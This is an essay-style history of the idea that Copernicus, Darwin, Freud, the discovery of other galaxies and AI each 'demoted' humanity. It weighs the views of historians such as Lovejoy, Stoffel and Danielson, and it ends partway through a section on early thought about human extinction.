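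Riccioli's case is the most useful here because he believed that the stars were humanity's servants and could have based his argument on that belief. He reviewed 126 arguments for and against Copernicus, including religious ones, but Danielson and Graney report that two scientific arguments decided the matter for him. The first was that a spinning Earth should deflect cannonballs and falling bodies, and nobody had observed this. The second was that the stars would have to be enormous if Copernicus was right. Riccioli's telescope made them look smaller than Brahe had thought, but it should also have revealed a smaller yearly shift in their positions. He still saw none, so the stars had to be even farther away, and therefore as big as before. The deflection and the yearly shift are both real, but astronomers and physicists first detected them in the nineteenth century.

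In this dispute it was the Copernicans who appealed to God. Christoph Rothmann told Brahe that a vast universe with vast stars suited an infinite Creator, since greater kings have greater palaces. Riccioli, a priest, answered that this argument could not be refuted but would not satisfy prudent people.

The enormous distances also raised the question of what all that space was for. In Galileo's *Dialogue* of 1632, Simplicio, who speaks for the old astronomy, asks whom a great void between Saturn and the stars could serve. His opponent Salviati replies that the Sun ripens a single grape as thoroughly as if it had nothing else to do. The grape loses nothing when the Sun does a thousand other things at the same time, and it would be foolish and envious to want the sunshine for itself. Galileo lets Simplicio keep the belief that God cares for humans but rejects the belief that God can have no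 other business.

### Promotion, loss and unease

Copernicus still thought that the world was made for us. In the preface to his book, addressed to Pope Paul III, he complains that philosophers cannot agree about the movements of a world machine "created for our sake" by the best of craftsmen. Kepler called humans the final purpose of all creation. Neither thought that moving the Earth from the centre made humans less important.

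Whether other readers thought the Earth had risen or fallen depended on how they saw the centre. Stoffel suspects that even those who thought it had lost a place of honour took comfort in seeing the Sun there. In his 2001 article he had made the stronger claim that people at the time were mostly delighted by the Sun's new position and not hurt by the Earth's.

In *An Anatomy of the World*, a 1611 poem mourning a girl who had died young, John Donne laments that the "new philosophy calls all in doubt". He writes that the Sun and the Earth are lost and that nobody is clever enough to say where to find them. A few lines later he complains that subjects and sons have forgotten their places. His grief is genuine, and histories that describe only the Earth's promotion overlook it. But he is grieving for a world in which everything had a known place, which people of any rank could miss, and he doesn't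 say that the Earth's place was the best.

The size of the universe troubled Blaise Pascal. "The eternal silence of these infinite spaces frightens me," he wrote in the *Pensées*, the notes that his friends published in 1670, after his death. His fear did not come from the Earth's move from the centre. In the passage where he describes how small the Earth is, he compares it with the vast circle that the Sun travels, so he is still describing a Sun that moves around the Earth. He answers the fear by arguing that the universe can crush a man as easily as a reed, but the man, unlike the universe, knows that he is dying, so human dignity lies in thought. Aquinas had said much the same about the soul and the stars four hundred years earlier.

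The historians are therefore right that people before Copernicus, with rare exceptions, did not base their dignity on living at the centre of the universe, so moving the Earth from the centre could not take it away. However, many of them believed that the universe existed for their sake. Copernicus believed this too, and nothing in his astronomy disproved it, although it became harder to say what use humans had for so many distant stars.

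## How Copernicus came to be remembered as a humiliation

The first writers known to have said that Copernicus hurt human vanity were his admirers, and they meant it as praise. *Was there an association made between Geocentrism and Anthropocentrism* quotes two of them. One was Cyrano de Bergerac, a French satirist who died in 1655. He compared people on the moving Earth to a man on a ship who thinks he is still and the shore is moving. He blamed their mistake partly on the "intolerable pride of human beings", who believe that nature was made for them alone.

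Bernard de Fontenelle's *Conversations on the Plurality of Worlds* (1686) is a dialogue between a philosopher and a marquise. The philosopher says that people who think all of nature exists for their use are like the madman in Athens who believed that every ship entering the port belonged to him. The marquise says that Copernicus "had no great kindness for the Earth". The philosopher replies that he is delighted, because Copernicus has "humbled the vanity of mankind", which had taken "the first and best situation" for itself.

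Cyrano complains that people believed the world existed for them, and this is fair, since many did. Fontenelle makes the same complaint but adds that they thought the centre was the best place to be, which historians reject. Çimen defends both men by pointing out that some medieval writers did connect a central Earth with human importance. That supports the complaint they share, but it doesn't show that people before Copernicus generally thought of the centre as the "best situation". Aristotle had called the centre the least honourable place, and Wilkins's opponents still called it the worst.

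Voltaire later mocked the belief that the universe was made for humans, without mentioning its centre. In *Micromégas*, a follower of Aquinas tells two giant visitors from other worlds that they, their suns and their stars were all made for man, and the giants choke with laughter. But Fontenelle's version was the one that spread. Goethe wrote that Copernicus had obliged the Earth to give up the "colossal privilege" of being the centre of the world. Singham points out that Goethe also wrongly implied that people had only just learned that the Earth was round.

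Singham dates the idea of a demotion to around 1650 and suggests that religious opponents of Copernicus may have spread it to turn people against the new astronomy by appealing to their pride. He names no opponent who did so. Cyrano and Fontenelle supported Copernicus and wanted their readers to enjoy the joke.

### From a joke about vanity to a list of defeats

In the nineteenth century the joke became a theory of history. *Origine et constitution d'un mythe historiographique* (Stoffel, 2012) traces this change from 1835 to 1925 through three movements that each found the theory useful.

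The first was positivism, the doctrine that real knowledge comes only from science. Its founder, Auguste Comte, argued in an 1835 lecture that theology depends on the idea of a universe arranged for humans. He thought that even an ordinary mind must find that idea absurd once it knows that the Earth is a minor body orbiting between Venus and Mars. He later claimed that the Church had condemned Galileo because it sensed this danger, whatever the official charges said. Comte thus made belief in a human purpose depend on the Earth's position, although Copernicus had kept that belief while arguing that the Earth orbits the Sun.

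Camille Flammarion, a French astronomer and populariser, brought Comte's argument to a very large audience. He was a devout Catholic as a boy, and he describes in his memoirs how astronomy undid his faith. He asked where Jesus could have been going when he ascended, since on a turning Earth the direction that is up at eight in the morning is down at eight in the evening. The Earth's orbit, he wrote, was the crack through which the whole Christian edifice seemed to him to collapse. His *Astronomie populaire* (1880) won a prize from the French Academy, and the education ministry chose it for public libraries. In it he comments on a small picture from the 1617 edition of Copernicus's book that shows the heavens outweighing the Earth on a pair of scales. He took this to mean that the Earth had been driven for ever from "a usurped throne".

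Darwinism turned the single defeat into a series. In 1868 the German zoologist Ernst Haeckel described two errors in the biblical account of creation. He credited Copernicus with refuting the first, the "geocentric error" that the Earth was at the centre of the universe. He credited the evolutionist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, later supported by Darwin, with refuting the second, the "anthropocentric error" that humans were the intended goal of life on Earth. Haeckel was more careful than Comte, because he treated the Earth's place and humanity's purpose as separate beliefs, refuted three centuries apart. But he also presented the two defeats as parallel, and other writers soon took up the comparison. In 1883 the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond called Darwin "the Copernicus of the organic world", and Haeckel pointed out in print that he had made the comparison first.

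By the end of the century, even people with no quarrel with religion assumed that the Earth's old position at the centre had been an honour. Julien Thirion, a Belgian priest who wrote on the history of Greek astronomy, called it the Earth's "place of honour".

### Freud's three blows

Sigmund Freud gave the series its best-known form in an essay first published in Hungarian, as *A pszichoanalízis egy nehézségéről*, in the literary magazine *Nyugat* on 1 January 1917. The English version is *One of the difficulties of psycho-analysis* (1920). He meant an emotional difficulty, because he wanted to explain why people disliked his theory.

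Freud says that scientific research has wounded humanity's narcissism, or self-love, three times. Copernicus struck the cosmological blow by showing that the Earth is not the still centre of the universe. Darwin struck the biological blow by showing that humans descend from animals and are neither different from them nor better. Psychoanalysis struck the third blow, which Freud calls psychological and "the most painful", by showing that much of mental life is unconscious. People therefore don't know or control their own minds as they assume they do, and the ego "is not master in its own house".

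Freud's first blow depends on his claim that people took the Earth's central position to be "a visible mark of its dominance in the universe". He cites nobody who believed this, and Galileo's opponents plainly did not, since they thought of the Earth as the place where the universe's filth collected.

The essay is also a defence of psychoanalysis. If people resist each great discovery because it wounds human pride, their resistance to Freud begins to look like a sign that he has made one. Freud writes that it is "no wonder" the ego refuses to believe in psychoanalysis. His follower Karl Abraham teased him in a letter about "your colleague Copernicus". Freud admitted that the list could give the impression that he was placing himself beside Copernicus and Darwin, and he used it again in 1925. Stoffel adds that Freud had taken the comparison of Copernicus and Darwin from Haeckel without acknowledgement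 and added himself to the end of it.

Freud also explained why people keep overrating themselves, which neither Fontenelle nor Comte had done in any detail. He thought they do it out of self-love, and that each time science corrects them they find something else to be proud of. This explanation makes it natural to expect more blows after the third.

### The story among scientists

Carl Sagan, the American astronomer and broadcaster, wrote the best-known recent version. In his account Copernicus delivers the first of a series of "Great Demotions", which goes on to take in the Sun's position in the galaxy, the galaxy's position among others, and human descent. Sagan (1994), in *Pale Blue Dot*, also discusses computers that write stories and fly aircraft. He compares "human intellectual uniqueness" to an island whose castaways watch the tide come a little further in each year. (Whether Darwin,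 the galaxies and the machines took anything away from humans is a separate question from whether Copernicus did.)

Part of Sagan's argument depends on the Earth's smallness rather than its position. In *Aberrations of Light*, an earlier chapter of the same book, he reports a suggestion from Ann Druyan, his wife and collaborator, to look at a photograph in which the Earth is a pale dot and try to convince yourself that God made the whole universe for one of the species living on it. The argument would be the same if the dot were exactly in the middle.

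Other scientists have repeated the story in a sentence or two. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky wrote that Copernicus "dethroned" the Earth from its "presumed centrality and preeminence", and the astronomer Martin Rees used the same verb. Freethought Blogs' *Was the Copernican model a demotion for human beings?* (2005) adds the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who wrote that since Copernicus "most of the remaining vestiges of human specialness have come into doubt". All three used the story as a quick, familiar example of science correcting human conceit, and none was writing a history of astronomy.

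It is harder to say how often students meet the story. Danielson said in his AAS lecture (2001) that almost all school science texts tell it. The historian of science Michael Keas counts it among the seven myths in his book *Unbelievable* (2018), and argues that such myths have entered science textbooks as well as popular culture. Singham also said that his version of the folklore was common in textbooks, but Oerter objected in *Dispelling myths and highlighting history of the heliocentric model* (2008) that Singham had cited only one. Oerter thought Singham was creating a new myth, in which physicists distort the history of their own subject. The printed remarks of Sagan, Rees and the others are enough to show that eminent scientists believed the story, but Danielson's claim about almost all school texts would need a count of textbooks to support it.

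### An honour read back into the past

Stoffel thinks the story began with an anachronism. By the later seventeenth century, educated people increasingly pictured a universe with the Sun in the middle, giving light and governing the planets, so they saw the centre as a place of honour. They knew their ancestors had put the Earth there and concluded that this had been meant to honour the Earth, because they no longer knew that people had once considered the centre the bottom of the universe. Galileo still knew this, but within a few generations even those who held on to the old astronomy had begun to forget it.

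Singham gives much the same explanation, and the dates support it. Galileo in 1610 and Wilkins in 1640 were arguing with people who thought the centre was a lowly place, while Fontenelle in 1686 thought it was the best place in the universe. Copernicus may have contributed to the misunderstanding. He described the centre as a throne to make it fit for the Sun, and later readers could easily suppose that it had already been considered a place of honour when people believed the Earth was there.

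People easily mistake a central position for an important one because the two often go together in ordinary life. A lecturer stands where everyone can see her, and people push towards the middle of a crowd to be near whoever matters. The word "anthropocentrism" adds to the confusion because it contains "centre" and can refer to either location or importance. Stoffel finds it ironic that those who tell the dethronement story usually warn against judging the heavens by human standards, yet assume that a central place has the same value in the universe as in a lecture hall.

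### Why the story outlived its refutation

The correction began in 1936, only about ten years after Freud's last version of his list. Stoffel divides it into three periods. The first consisted of passing remarks. Full refutations began in about 1970, when Claude Savary and Raymond Montpetit argued over Freud's use of Copernicus, and popular accounts have appeared since about 2000. Yet when the student in Stoffel's dialogue hears the old story described as a myth, he first responds that "everyone knows that!"

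People remember Copernicus as a humiliation partly because the dethronement story is short and clear, while the correct account requires explaining Aristotle's physics. The story is also partly true. Many people before Copernicus thought the world was made for them, and many since have felt small when thinking about the size of the universe.

Stoffel's more interesting suggestion is that the story flatters those who tell it. In the story, the ancients drew their dignity from a position that someone else had given them. The moderns lost that position by finding out the truth, even though it contradicted their senses and hurt their pride. In doing so they earned a better kind of dignity, based on intellect and courage. Danielson (2009), in *The Copernican Demotion of Humans*, had already made a similar point, writing that the supposed dethronement "actually enthrones us modern 'scientific'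 humans". Stoffel also credits earlier authors, including the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi and the theologian Karl Barth.

The best evidence is an explicit statement by Comte. In the 1835 lecture, he concedes that the discovery of the Earth's motion must have deeply humiliated human vanity, but he holds that it also gave people a higher sense of their "true intellectual dignity", because the truth was so hard to reach from their position. He credits this thought to the astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace. Comte adds that if the universe had been arranged for people, it would be childish of them to take credit for it, since they would only have enjoyed their good luck. As things are, they can be proud of what they have found out. Comte calls this "the most honourable" view for human nature once society has developed far enough.

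Comte shows that a teller could find the story flattering, but not that this is why it has lasted, and other tellers found no comfort in it. Friedrich Nietzsche wrote in 1887 that since Copernicus man seems to have been on a slope, rolling faster and faster away from the centre towards nothingness. Flammarion was badly shaken before he decided that astronomy would be the religion of the future. Stoffel allows for this by distinguishing optimistic, nostalgic and merely resigned versions, but flattery explains the optimistic one much better than the others. Rees and Dobzhansky may simply have been repeating what they had read.

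Stoffel's suggestion is therefore an interpretation, and he warns that his summary of it is "quick and provocative". It is also uncomfortably similar to Freud's explanation. Freud said people resist a truth because it wounds their pride, and Stoffel says they keep an error because it satisfies their pride. Both claims are easy to make about an opponent and hard for the opponent to disprove.

The idea that the story survived because it is flattering could still be tested. A count of versions published since 1650 could show whether writers who report the humiliation usually go on to praise human reason, and whether the versions that do were reprinted and imitated more than the gloomy ones. An experiment could test whether the people proudest of modern science are the slowest to accept the historians' correction, compared with a correction of an equally familiar error that flatters nobody. Stoffel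 offers neither kind of evidence. He gathered his examples to trace where the story came from, and they cannot show why it survived.

Comte replaced one dignity with another, which matters even if it has nothing to do with why the story survived, because it makes intelligence the measure of human worth. Earlier philosophers had also placed human dignity in the mind, but Aquinas located it in the rational soul and Pascal in our knowledge that we die, and a human being has both without discovering anything. Comte's dignity is a reward for discovery, so anything else that makes discoveries can earn it too. AI now competes with humans on this measure. Someone who took comfort in the thought that humans had at least discovered they weren't at the centre may feel that a machine that is better at discovery takes that comfort away.

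Comte's argument doesn't require humans to be the best at astronomy. In the same lecture he imagines inhabitants of Venus and Mars, who would have as much reason as we do to think the world was made for them. Their astronomers, if they had any, would presumably have corrected this mistake too, perhaps sooner than Copernicus did, but his achievement would be the same.

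## Darwin, the galaxies, the unconscious and AI as further demotions

The dethronement story begins with Copernicus, but a reader could accept the historians' findings about him and still think that Darwin, the astronomers of the 1920s, Freud or AI lowered humanity's standing. Judging each case requires asking what people believed beforehand, what the research found, and whether humans lost a central place, a central purpose or a high rank.

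### The middle of the chain

Cambria and colleagues write that Darwin displaced humans "from the apex of beings", but few educated Europeans before him would have put humans there. Many believed in the chain of being, which ranked angels above humans. In *The Great Chain of Being*, Lovejoy names three principles behind it. Plenitude meant that every kind of thing that could exist did exist. Continuity meant that neighbouring kinds differed only slightly. Gradation meant that each kind was a little more perfect than the one below it.

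Humans came somewhere in the middle. A 1712 essay in *The Spectator*, reprinted in the online collection The Mind is a Metaphor, calls man "the middle Link between Angels and Brutes". Lovejoy explains that the middle usually meant the point where merely animal life ended and intellectual life began, not halfway up, and that this point could be quite near the bottom. John Locke thought there were far more kinds of creature above us than below, because we are much further from God's perfection than from the lowest form of existence. William Petty, writing in 1677, thought there might be millions of creatures superior to man. A woman who published her reflections in 1710 imagined these higher minds watching us "with a scornful Smile", though with some pity. In Alexander Pope's version, they exhibit Isaac Newton as we exhibit an ape.

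The young Immanuel Kant placed superior minds on the outer planets rather than in heaven. He reasoned that bodies on Jupiter and Saturn, which get less of the Sun's heat, must consist of lighter and finer matter than ours, and that finer matter allows quicker thought. He concluded that humans think slowly because they live too near the Sun. The argument is worthless as astronomy, but it shows how natural it seemed in the eighteenth century to believe that more intelligent beings existed somewhere.

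Continuity also brought humans closer to the animals below them. Locke remarked that some animals seem to have as much reason as some people. Viscount Bolingbroke, whose ideas Pope put into verse, called man the principal inhabitant of the planet but thought humans were superior to other animals only in degree, and often only slightly. Lovejoy concludes that many readers had stopped believing in a wide gap between humans and animals long before they accepted that one species could descend from another.

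Lovejoy's sources are mostly philosophers, poets and clergymen, and less bookish people may have felt far superior to their animals. Lovejoy himself says the Church had often encouraged that feeling. Some writers also narrowed the gap between humans and animals by ranking other peoples close to apes. The English essayist Soame Jenyns humbled Africans much more than himself when he placed the chimpanzee beside the "Hottentot", an insulting name for the Khoikhoi of southern Africa, and put Newton at the top of the chain.

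In 1735 the Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus classified humans as four-footed animals, in the same order as apes and sloths. According to the Linnean Society's *Linnaeus and Race*, a Dutch colleague, Gronovius, protested that man surpassed all other living things, which God had created for his "delight and benefit". Scholars were still complaining in 1747, when Linnaeus challenged the whole world to name a difference between humans and apes that would justify putting them in separate genera. "I certainly know none," he wrote, as translated in National Geographic's *If We Evolved From Monkeys…*. He did, however, distinguish humans from the other animals in their order by their ability to obey the instruction "know thyself". According to the magazine Sapiens, a Muslim scholar had already connected humans with apes in the twelfth century.

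### What Darwin took away

None of these writers had to believe that humans and apes shared ancestors. Most Christians believed that God had made the first humans directly, and Darwin argued against this belief in *The Descent of Man* (1871). The closing chapter, which MIT OpenCourseWare reprints, lists his evidence. A human embryo closely resembles a dog's. The human skull and limbs follow the same plan as those of other mammals, regardless of how each animal uses them. People are occasionally born with muscles that monkeys have but humans normally lack. Common descent with other mammals explains all of these facts, which would be odd if humans had a separate origin. Darwin concluded that nobody who considered the facts together could still believe that man is "the work of a separate act of creation".

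Darwin also weakened the argument from design. William Paley had argued in *Natural Theology* (1802) that an eye, like a watch, has parts so well fitted to their job that somebody must have designed it. Natural selection explains the fit without a designer. Individuals vary, and some variations help them survive and breed. Offspring inherit the helpful variations, which add up over many generations until the result looks designed.

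These were real losses, and they concern purpose. But Gronovius treated two beliefs about purpose as one, and it helps to separate them. The first is that other creatures exist for our benefit. Lovejoy shows that leading thinkers had rejected this idea two centuries before Darwin. René Descartes pointed out that countless things exist, or used to exist, that no human has ever seen or used. The theologian William King called it absurd to think that the Earth was made for mankind and not for the universe. Popular writers were still defending the idea in the eighteenth century. François Fénelon, a French archbishop, had even suggested keeping fierce animals in remote regions so that aggressive men could fight them instead of each other.

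Darwin damaged the other belief, that somebody intended humans to exist. He removed the best evidence for it in the natural world, but he did not show it to be false. In the same chapter, he argued that explaining the origin of a species by descent is no more irreligious than explaining the birth of a baby by reproduction, and he wrote that our minds refuse to accept either as the result of blind chance. Since Darwin, people who believe that humans were intended have had to base that belief on something other than how human bodies work.

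Darwin did not think he had lowered humanity's rank. He wrote that man may be excused some pride at having risen "to the very summit of the organic scale", even if not by his own efforts, and that humans might hope to rise further. He considered the moral sense the greatest difference between humans and other animals, although he thought it had grown out of social instincts that many of them share. The same chapter ends with the phrase "indelible stamp of his lowly origin", but a lowly origin is compatible with a high position.

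The summit is higher than the place Locke and Pope had given us. Darwin's scale contained only living organisms, so removing the angels moved humans from the middle to the top. But this promotion is no more secure than the earlier ranking. Natural selection fits organisms to their circumstances, and a family tree has no top. Humans, oak trees and mushrooms are all living tips of the same tree. If modern biologists are right about this, evolution removed the scale of nature rather than moving humans down it, and also removed the idea that biology could confirm anyone's superiority. Darwin had not quite accepted this. A page before he mentions the summit, he wrote that he would as soon descend from a brave monkey as from a "savage", so he was still ranking people much as Jenyns had.

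### The Sun's place among the stars

Freud left the galaxies off his list, but Sagan and many later writers include them, and here humans did lose a central place. From William Herschel in the 1780s to Jacobus Kapteyn in the early twentieth century, astronomers who mapped the Milky Way by counting stars put the Sun near the middle, because they found roughly similar numbers of stars in every direction along its band. The counts were similar mainly because dust hides distant stars, which makes an observer seem to be at the centre of the stars that remain visible.

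Harlow Shapley used globular clusters, tight balls of many thousands of stars that lie mostly outside the dust. Most of them are on one side of our sky. In 1918 Shapley reasoned that so large a group should be spread evenly around the centre of the galaxy, so we must be well off to one side. He put the centre about 60,000 light-years from the Sun, in a galaxy about 300,000 light-years across. Astronomers now estimate about 26,000 and 100,000 light-years, but he was right about the direction of the centre.

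Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, cared about the Sun's position. In *Man's Place in the Universe* (1903), he argued that life needed the special conditions near the middle of the Milky Way, and he thought this supported his belief that the universe exists to produce human souls. Astronomers who reviewed the argument were mostly unimpressed, and Shapley later showed that the Sun is not near the middle. Wallace fits the dethronement story far better than Copernicus's opponents do, because he thought the central place was a privilege, tied it to a central purpose, and was wrong about the place. But he was unusual in his own time, and there is little sign that Shapley's finding upset many people.

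Edwin Hubble's discovery came a few years later. Astronomers disagreed about whether the spiral nebulae, which look like smudges of light, were clouds inside the Milky Way or separate systems of stars. To settle this, Hubble needed to know how far away they were. Henrietta Leavitt had found that certain pulsating stars, called Cepheids, are more luminous the more slowly they pulsate. Astronomers can therefore calculate a Cepheid's luminosity, *L*, by timing its pulses. Its apparent brightness, *F*, falls with the square of its distance, *d*, so *F* = *L*/(4π*d*²), or *d* = √(*L*/4π*F*). If one of two equally luminous stars looks a hundred times fainter, it is ten times as far away.

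In October 1923 Hubble found a Cepheid in the Andromeda nebula and excitedly wrote "VAR!", for "variable", on the photographic plate, according to *100 years ago, Edwin Hubble proved our Milky Way galaxy isn't alone*. Discover's *January 1, 1925* explains that he used the star's 31-day cycle to calculate a distance of 930,000 light-years. Henry Norris Russell read Hubble's paper to the American Astronomical Society on the first day of 1925, and Fraknoi (2024) marked the centenary of that date in *Celebrating the Centennial of Galaxies January 1 2025*. NASA now gives the star's distance as 2.2 million light-years, more than twice Hubble's figure. His conclusion that the nebula lay outside our galaxy still held, because 930,000 light-years was far outside even Shapley's oversized Milky Way. NASA now counts our galaxy as one of hundreds of billions.

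### How small the Earth already was

Most people who feel humbled by galaxies are thinking of size. That feeling is much older than the telescope. Ptolemy's *Almagest*, the second-century textbook of Earth-centred astronomy, assumes near the start that the Earth has "the relation of a point" to the sphere of the stars (translated in MacTutor's *Ptolemy's hypotheses of astronomy*). Ptolemy used this smallness to explain how the Earth could stay in place without support. People find that strange, he wrote, because they judge by their own experience of heavy things. If they realised how tiny the Earth is beside the heavens, they would find it easier to believe that the heavens could hold it still by pressing on it equally from all sides.

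Later writers also drew morals from the smallness of the Earth. In a passage that Lovejoy quotes, Maimonides calculated that a walk from the centre of the Earth to the top of Saturn's sphere would take about 8,700 years, which Lovejoy converts to 125 million miles. Maimonides placed the stars further away still and held that each had more than ninety times the volume of the Earth. He asked how anyone could think that all this existed to serve them. The French poet Guillaume du Bartas told kings that a man who conquered the whole Earth would have won "a nit, a nothing". Du Bartas rejected Copernicus, and Lovejoy says that the Earth's smallness was a favourite theme among people who did.

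Andromeda is about a hundred billion times as far away as Maimonides placed the top of Saturn's sphere. It is doubtful that this should make anyone feel proportionately less important, because Maimonides had already compared the Earth to a point, and nothing is smaller than a point. But the universe did lose its edge and its recognisable shape. Lovejoy compares living in the old universe, which was immense but bounded, to living in a walled town. He thinks that people lost much more when they gave up the idea of any centre at all than when they moved the centre from the Earth to the Sun. By his account, the idea that the universe has no centre was fairly widely accepted before 1700. By then many educated people believed that the stars were suns scattered irregularly through space, so Hubble greatly extended a disorder that was already familiar.

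Other galaxies make it harder to believe that everything exists for us, for the same reason that the distant stars did in Galileo's day. They have not affected humanity's rank, because nobody has found anyone living in them. Kant correctly suggested in 1755 that the nebulae were other Milky Ways, but nobody has found the brilliant inhabitants of Saturn he described in the same book.

### The unconscious with and without Freud

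Freud's own addition to the list, the unconscious, counts as a demotion only if people believed they were masters of their minds. Few moralists before him would have agreed. St Paul complained that he did the evil he did not want to do. *The Spectator* described humanity, the middle link in the chain of being, as suffering from a "perpetual War of Passions", and the Swiss poet Albrecht von Haller told people that they boast of their reason and never use it. Lovejoy points out that the chain of being made this conflict look unavoidable, since a creature half animal and half spirit was bound to want incompatible things.

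These writers thought that people lacked self-control, but mostly assumed that people knew which of their desires were in conflict. Freud claimed that they often do not. Cambria and colleagues summarise his central idea as the claim that the subject "is not transparent to itself", and describe a rationalisation as an explanation that works like an anaesthetic. Freud's idea combines several claims, and the evidence for them is uneven, but Cambria and colleagues treat it as an established discovery on a level with those of Copernicus and Darwin.

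The first claim is that much of mental life is unconscious. Freud added the explanation that the mind pushes painful or forbidden wishes out of awareness, which he called repression. He also claimed that repressed wishes come back in disguise, as dreams, slips of the tongue and nervous symptoms, and that an analyst can work out what the wishes are. His evidence for this explanation came largely from his patients. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum objected in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984) that patients may produce the memories and associations their analyst expects, so their agreement cannot confirm the theory.

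Later psychologists have found good evidence for the first claim without relying on repression. For *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. About 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the experimenters suggested it. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected. Most failed to notice, and some explained their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

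Repression presumably doesn't explain why people chose the stockings on the right. The simplest explanation is that people do not observe how they make such choices, so they offer a reason that sounds plausible. Both experiments show that a sincere explanation can be an invention. But they used quick choices between similar things, where people may have had no good reason to report, so they don't show that someone who has thought for a year about changing her career is equally wrong about her reasons. *The Fourth Humiliation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls Freud "undeniable" because everyone has had thoughts that seem to come from nowhere. That experience supports only the first claim, and people had it long before Freud.

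So humans know themselves less well than many had assumed. That is a loss of confidence, but it has nothing to do with place, purpose or rank. Freud's "house", where the ego is not master, is a metaphor, and no other animal is known to understand its own motives better. Linnaeus's definition of humans, "know thyself", still holds, because it is advice, and people who already knew themselves would not need it.

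### AI and the apex of intelligence

*Who Are You, AI?*, an article by Fleischhacker, Ivkić and Roithmayr, calls AI a potential fourth humiliation after those of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud. Cambria and colleagues make the same case at much greater length and call the new step a "cognitive decentering".

Their history of the first decentering is the standard one. They write that an Earth-centred universe reinforced "the idea of human exceptionalism and divine favor", and that many people felt its loss as a loss of cosmic significance. They cite Kuhn, although he also recorded the opposite worry, that the Earth had been raised into the heavens. They cite neither Lovejoy nor any of the historians who followed him. They also call Galileo's observations "irrefutable evidence" that the Earth was not the centre of the cosmos. His observations showed that Venus goes round the Sun and that Jupiter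 has moons, but both are also true in Brahe's system, where the Earth stays at the centre.

Although these errors do not affect what the paper reports about machines, they weaken its claim that AI continues a series of humiliations, because few people at the time seem to have felt the first one.

The AI step has a similar problem. Cambria and colleagues say that AI challenges a "long-held assumption" that humans are at the apex of intelligence. But Locke, Petty, Pope and Kant took it for granted that far better minds existed, and some of them thought this was good for human modesty. People could think of humans as the cleverest beings anywhere only after they had stopped believing in angels and had found no inhabitants on Saturn. Nearly everyone in Pope's time and in Darwin's did believe that humans were the cleverest creatures on Earth, and AI threatens that position.

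The paper's idea of cognitive decentering combines two claims, the first of which is that intelligence does not require a living body. Cambria and colleagues stress that present AI models not just logic but also intuition, which had seemed the more human of the two. They imagine a world where all cats are one sex and all dogs the other. Logic can't be used to work out which is which, but they write that most men in Western culture find it obvious that the dogs would be male, because their brains represent "dog" and "man" in similar ways. Artificial neural networks pick up the same sort of similarities. If this is right, people were mistaken about what machines could ever do, much as they were mistaken about where humans came from before Darwin.

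The other claim is that machines outperform people. The paper at first disclaims broad "cognitive superiority" and claims only strong performance on particular tasks, but its conclusion refers to "superhuman performance" in fields from scientific discovery to art. Its examples include AlphaGo, which defeated professional players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins in hours where human teams would need months or years. These examples show that AI surpasses people at some demanding intellectual work, but not that it does so in every field.

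This is a loss of rank, at least in ability, whereas in the earlier steps people gave up beliefs that had always been false. The Earth was already moving before Copernicus said so, and humans were already related to apes when Gronovius complained about it. But humans really were the best Go players on Earth until people built something better.

Darwin and AI therefore caused the most substantial losses. Darwin removed evidence that anyone had intended humans to exist, while AI is removing humans' lead in ability.

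| Step | What people believed before | What researchers found | What humans lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | God made humans separately; they ranked below angels and above animals | Humans share ancestors with other animals, and selection can produce the look of design | Purpose: the main natural evidence that someone intended humans. Rank: the support of a natural scale |
| Galaxies | The Sun lay near the middle of the Milky Way, perhaps the only galaxy | The Sun lies well off-centre in one galaxy among hundreds of billions | Place: the Sun's central position, which few had valued |
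| The unconscious | People often fail to control their desires but know what they are | People often misreport the causes of their own choices; repression is much less certain | None of the three, but some confidence in self-knowledge |
| AI | Humans are the most intelligent creatures on Earth | Machines can reason, and surpass people at some tasks | Rank: first place in ability, so far only in part |

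## What people have concluded about human survival from these discoveries

Some people who accepted the new astronomy concluded that the end of humanity would be a small loss, usually because the universe seemed to contain plenty of other humans. Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, has collected many of their remarks. In *X-risk* (2020), he argues that worry about human extinction is modern, and that the science and philosophy of the Enlightenment made it possible.

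If the Earth is a planet, other planets may be like it. Many people who drew this conclusion also believed that a good God, or a bountiful nature, would not leave so much room empty, so they assumed that other planets had inhabitants, usually ones much like us. In such a universe, there would still be humans even if a comet killed everyone on Earth. Moynihan (2026), in *The History of Contingency and Future-Oriented Thought*, writes that Copernicus's revolution made people feel small but "didn't initially make them feel lonely".

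In Moynihan's account, geology began to undermine this assurance. The lowest rocks held no fossils, so the Earth had once been lifeless, and other worlds might be lifeless too. By 1800 naturalists accepted that species could die out for good. Darwin explained that a lost species does not come back because each species depends on an unbroken line of ancestors. In the twentieth century, evidence for the Big Bang removed the infinite past in which chance could have produced humans repeatedly. Astronomers also began listening for signals from other civilisations and heard nothing. Human extinction now looked like a loss that nothing elsewhere would make up for.

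### A universe with humans to spare

The English astronomer Thomas Wright provides the clearest eighteenth-century example. In 1750 he estimated that about 170 million worlds were within view on a clear night, and supposed that humans lived on them. He suggested that the destruction of a world might matter no more to God than a common accident does to us, and that doomsdays might be as frequent elsewhere as births and deaths are here. The Conversation's *The end of the world*, in which Moynihan summarises his research, treats the remark as typical of its time. Wright found the idea so cheerful that he wondered why everyone did not take up astronomy, but much of his cheerfulness came from his belief that the stars nearly proved the soul immortal.

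Other writers expected humans to reappear on Earth after going extinct. At a dinner in the 1760s, someone asked the philosopher Denis Diderot whether humans would go extinct. He said yes, but added that after several million years the "biped animal who carries the name man" would appear again. In 1777 the naturalist Georges Buffon imagined every living thing dying at the same instant, and thought nature would soon produce much the same kinds again. He believed species existed as indestructible seeds, which needed only the right conditions to grow. Neither man based this expectation on the Earth's position or on other planets.

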